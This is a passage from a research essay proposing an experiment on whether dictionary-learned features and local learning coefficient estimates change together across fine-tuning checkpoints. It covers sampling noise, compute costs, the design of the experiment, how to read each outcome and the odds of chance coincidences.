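Adding the correction to the original weights and sampling over all the resulting weights would avoid this jump. But LoRA minimises the loss only within the small set of corrections that the adapter can express, so the loss may still slope in other directions, even at the final checkpoint. Full fine-tuning is simpler for a first experiment.

### Small changes and noisy estimates

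*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compiles the learning rates used to train a set of published checkpoints. The median was $5\times10^{-6}$ for SFT and $5\times10^{-7}$ for reinforcement learning and preference training. Adam, the usual optimiser, rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one update, so a thousand updates at $5\times10^{-7}$ move a weight by about 0.0005 at most.

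In Wang and colleagues' sampler, a weight that hardly affects the loss varies around its starting value with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about 0.0045. A typical sample is then at least nine times further from the checkpoint than the checkpoint is from the start of training. This distance doesn't necessarily hide the change, because training moves weights in directions that matter to the loss, while most of the sampler's noise is in directions that don't. Still, it is a good reason to begin with SFT, where the weights can move about ten times as far.

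DPO's effect may also be concentrated in a small part of the model. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the entries in DPO's gradient vectors were near zero, compared with 4–20% for SFT, in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. This happens because the gradients from the preferred and rejected responses largely cancel. A refined LLC, restricted to the most affected weights, might detect a change that a whole-model estimate would miss. However, Adam complicates this because it enlarges small gradients.

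More chains reduce the sampling noise, but slowly. If estimates from single chains vary with standard deviation $s$, and researchers run $m$ chains at each of two checkpoints, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/m}$. Detecting a change of size $\Delta$ at two standard errors takes

$$m\geq\frac{8s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

chains per checkpoint. With $s=5$, a change of 5 needs 8 chains and a change of 2 needs 50. Using the same batches and the same random noise at both checkpoints should reduce the number, since part of the error would cancel.

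Extra chains cannot show how much the curve would vary if the model were trained again. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) makes a similar criticism of susceptibilities. They are estimated by sampling around a single checkpoint, so they do not show whether checkpoints differ more from each other than independent continuations of training do.

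### The amount of computation

Sampling is quick for small transformers. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used eight chains of 4,000 steps per checkpoint and needed about one TPU-hour per training run. But Wang and colleagues needed about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, among Nvidia's fastest chips, for one checkpoint of their 9-billion-parameter model.

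An LLC estimate should take far less than that. Wang and colleagues took 100 samples from each of four chains and needed the loss of every training pair at each sample, which required about 30 million evaluations. The sampler processed only 192,000 pairs. Even if a gradient takes three times as much compute as an evaluation, sampling was about 2% of the total, or 40 GPU-hours. This fits Timaeus's claim that a few hundred samples from a handful of chains often give consistent measurements in large models. Consistent estimates can still be biased, though, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory gives little control over how closely their samples match the intended distribution.

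### A joint experiment

A first experiment could fine-tune all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one SFT dataset, with five seeds under each of two learning-rate schedules. The only obstacle to saving many checkpoints is disk space, at about 3 GB per checkpoint. Researchers could save a checkpoint after each of the first 50 updates, then save less often. This would be much denser than in earlier work, where Schreiber and Goldstein saved every five steps and Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints per epoch.

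The LLC estimates could use 13 checkpoints from each run, most of them early, which gives 12 intervals per run. The ten runs share the step-0 checkpoint, so there are 121 different checkpoints. Estimating the LLC at each one for both the pretraining and fine-tuning losses makes 242 estimates. With eight chains per estimate, and scaling down from the 9-billion-parameter model, these would take roughly 3,200 GPU-hours, which is a lot for an academic group but little for a large developer.

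To track the features, researchers could train one dictionary on activations from all ten runs, using fixed text, and then freeze it, as in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They would need to include answer tokens as well as prompt tokens, and check the reconstruction error at every checkpoint. A frozen dictionary can miss short-lived features, so a second analysis could fine-tune a dictionary from checkpoint to checkpoint and count only movement larger than a null step produces.

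The two schedules would help distinguish changes caused by learning from changes caused by the schedule itself. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a transition in LoRA runs at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$. After the fourth epoch, the effective number of words competing to be the next token fell from 9.9 to 1.1, with no visible kink in the loss. At $5\times10^{-5}$, the transition did not occur within ten epochs, which the paper attributes to a threshold in the learning rate. But the learning rate summed over ten epochs at the lower rate equals the sum over only 2.5 epochs at the higher one, so the lower-rate runs may have stopped too soon.

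The slower schedule should therefore use half the learning rate for twice as many updates, with the same number of warm-up steps. A boundary that depends on how much the model has learned should then come at about twice the step number, while one caused by the end of warm-up should stay at the same step.

Reinforcement learning could follow once the method works for SFT. The feature measurements for that experiment are already practical. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on only 5,120 responses per run and took measurements at 21 checkpoints. It chose its features before training began, which avoids the bias of selecting those that are prominent at the end. It used held-out problems to choose them and included five neutral features as controls.

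Researchers would also have to define the events in advance. A feature burst could be an interval in which far more groups of related features change than in the control analyses, and an LLC turning point could be a reversal of slope larger than two standard errors.

### Four possible outcomes

If features and the LLC change together, under both losses and in most seeds, that would be the best evidence yet for a representational stage in post-training. But they could also change together because of a common cause, such as a brief spike in update size. A spike would disturb both the features and the loss landscape without creating a lasting new structure. If the features return to their earlier strengths within a few checkpoints, a spike is the more likely explanation.

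A feature burst with a flat LLC could mean the model has started to use existing abilities differently. Learning to put answers in a wrapper might look like this, since a few directions are enough to produce the behavior. The LLC estimate might also be too noisy to show the change. Estimating an LLC refined to the layer where the burst occurred would be a better test than adding sampling chains to the whole-model estimate.

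The LLC could also reach a turning point while the features stay steady. The dictionary might have missed a new structure, in which case its reconstruction error should rise or a dictionary for another layer should show a change. If neither happens, the first explanations to check are a shrinking gradient and growing confidence, which can change the LLC estimate without any reorganisation. If the turning point appears under only one loss, that would also suggest this kind of cause.

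Finding no abrupt change in either measure makes gradual drift more plausible only if the experiment could have detected a transition. Researchers could test this by switching the training data partway through an extra run and analysing that run without knowing the step at which the switch happened. Both methods should find the switch. If they don't, the lack of abrupt changes in the original run is only weak evidence for gradual drift.

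### Coincidences by chance

Suppose one run has two feature bursts and two LLC turning points, each pair in two different intervals out of 12. If the two pairs are placed at random, the chance that they have no interval in common is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{2}}{\binom{12}{2}}=\frac{45}{66}\approx 0.68.$$

The probability that at least one turning point matches a burst by chance is therefore about 0.32, and the probability that both do is 1/66, or about 0.015. One match in a single run is weak evidence.

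Less strict assumptions make coincidences more common:

| Rule | At least one match | Both turning points match |
|---|---|---|
| Same interval, anywhere in the run | 0.32 | 0.015 |
| Same interval, all events in the first six | 0.60 | 0.067 |
| Same or neighbouring interval, anywhere in the run | 0.69 | 0.17 |

The second row matters because fine-tuning often changes a model fastest at the start. Spacing the early checkpoints more closely reduces the problem. Accepting a match with either loss would also raise the 0.32, to 0.54 if the two curves were independent.

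*Learning to Read Out* tests coincidences more flexibly. It shifts each measure in time by a random amount, wrapping the end of the curve round to the beginning, and checks how often the shifted curves line up at least as closely as the real ones. This preserves the shape of each curve. But with 12 intervals, two curves have only 12 relative positions, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/12. Shifting also moves early bursts to late in the run, where they would rarely occur, so an ordinary early coincidence can look unusual.

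It would be more convincing to predict the coincidence in advance. If a burst and a turning point both fall in the fourth interval of the first run, researchers can predict the same result for a second seed before they analyse it. Under random placement, a burst and a turning point each have a 1/6 chance of falling in that interval, so the chance of both is 1/36. For two new seeds, it is less than 1 in 1,000. The same prediction should then hold under the slower schedule, at about twice the step number.
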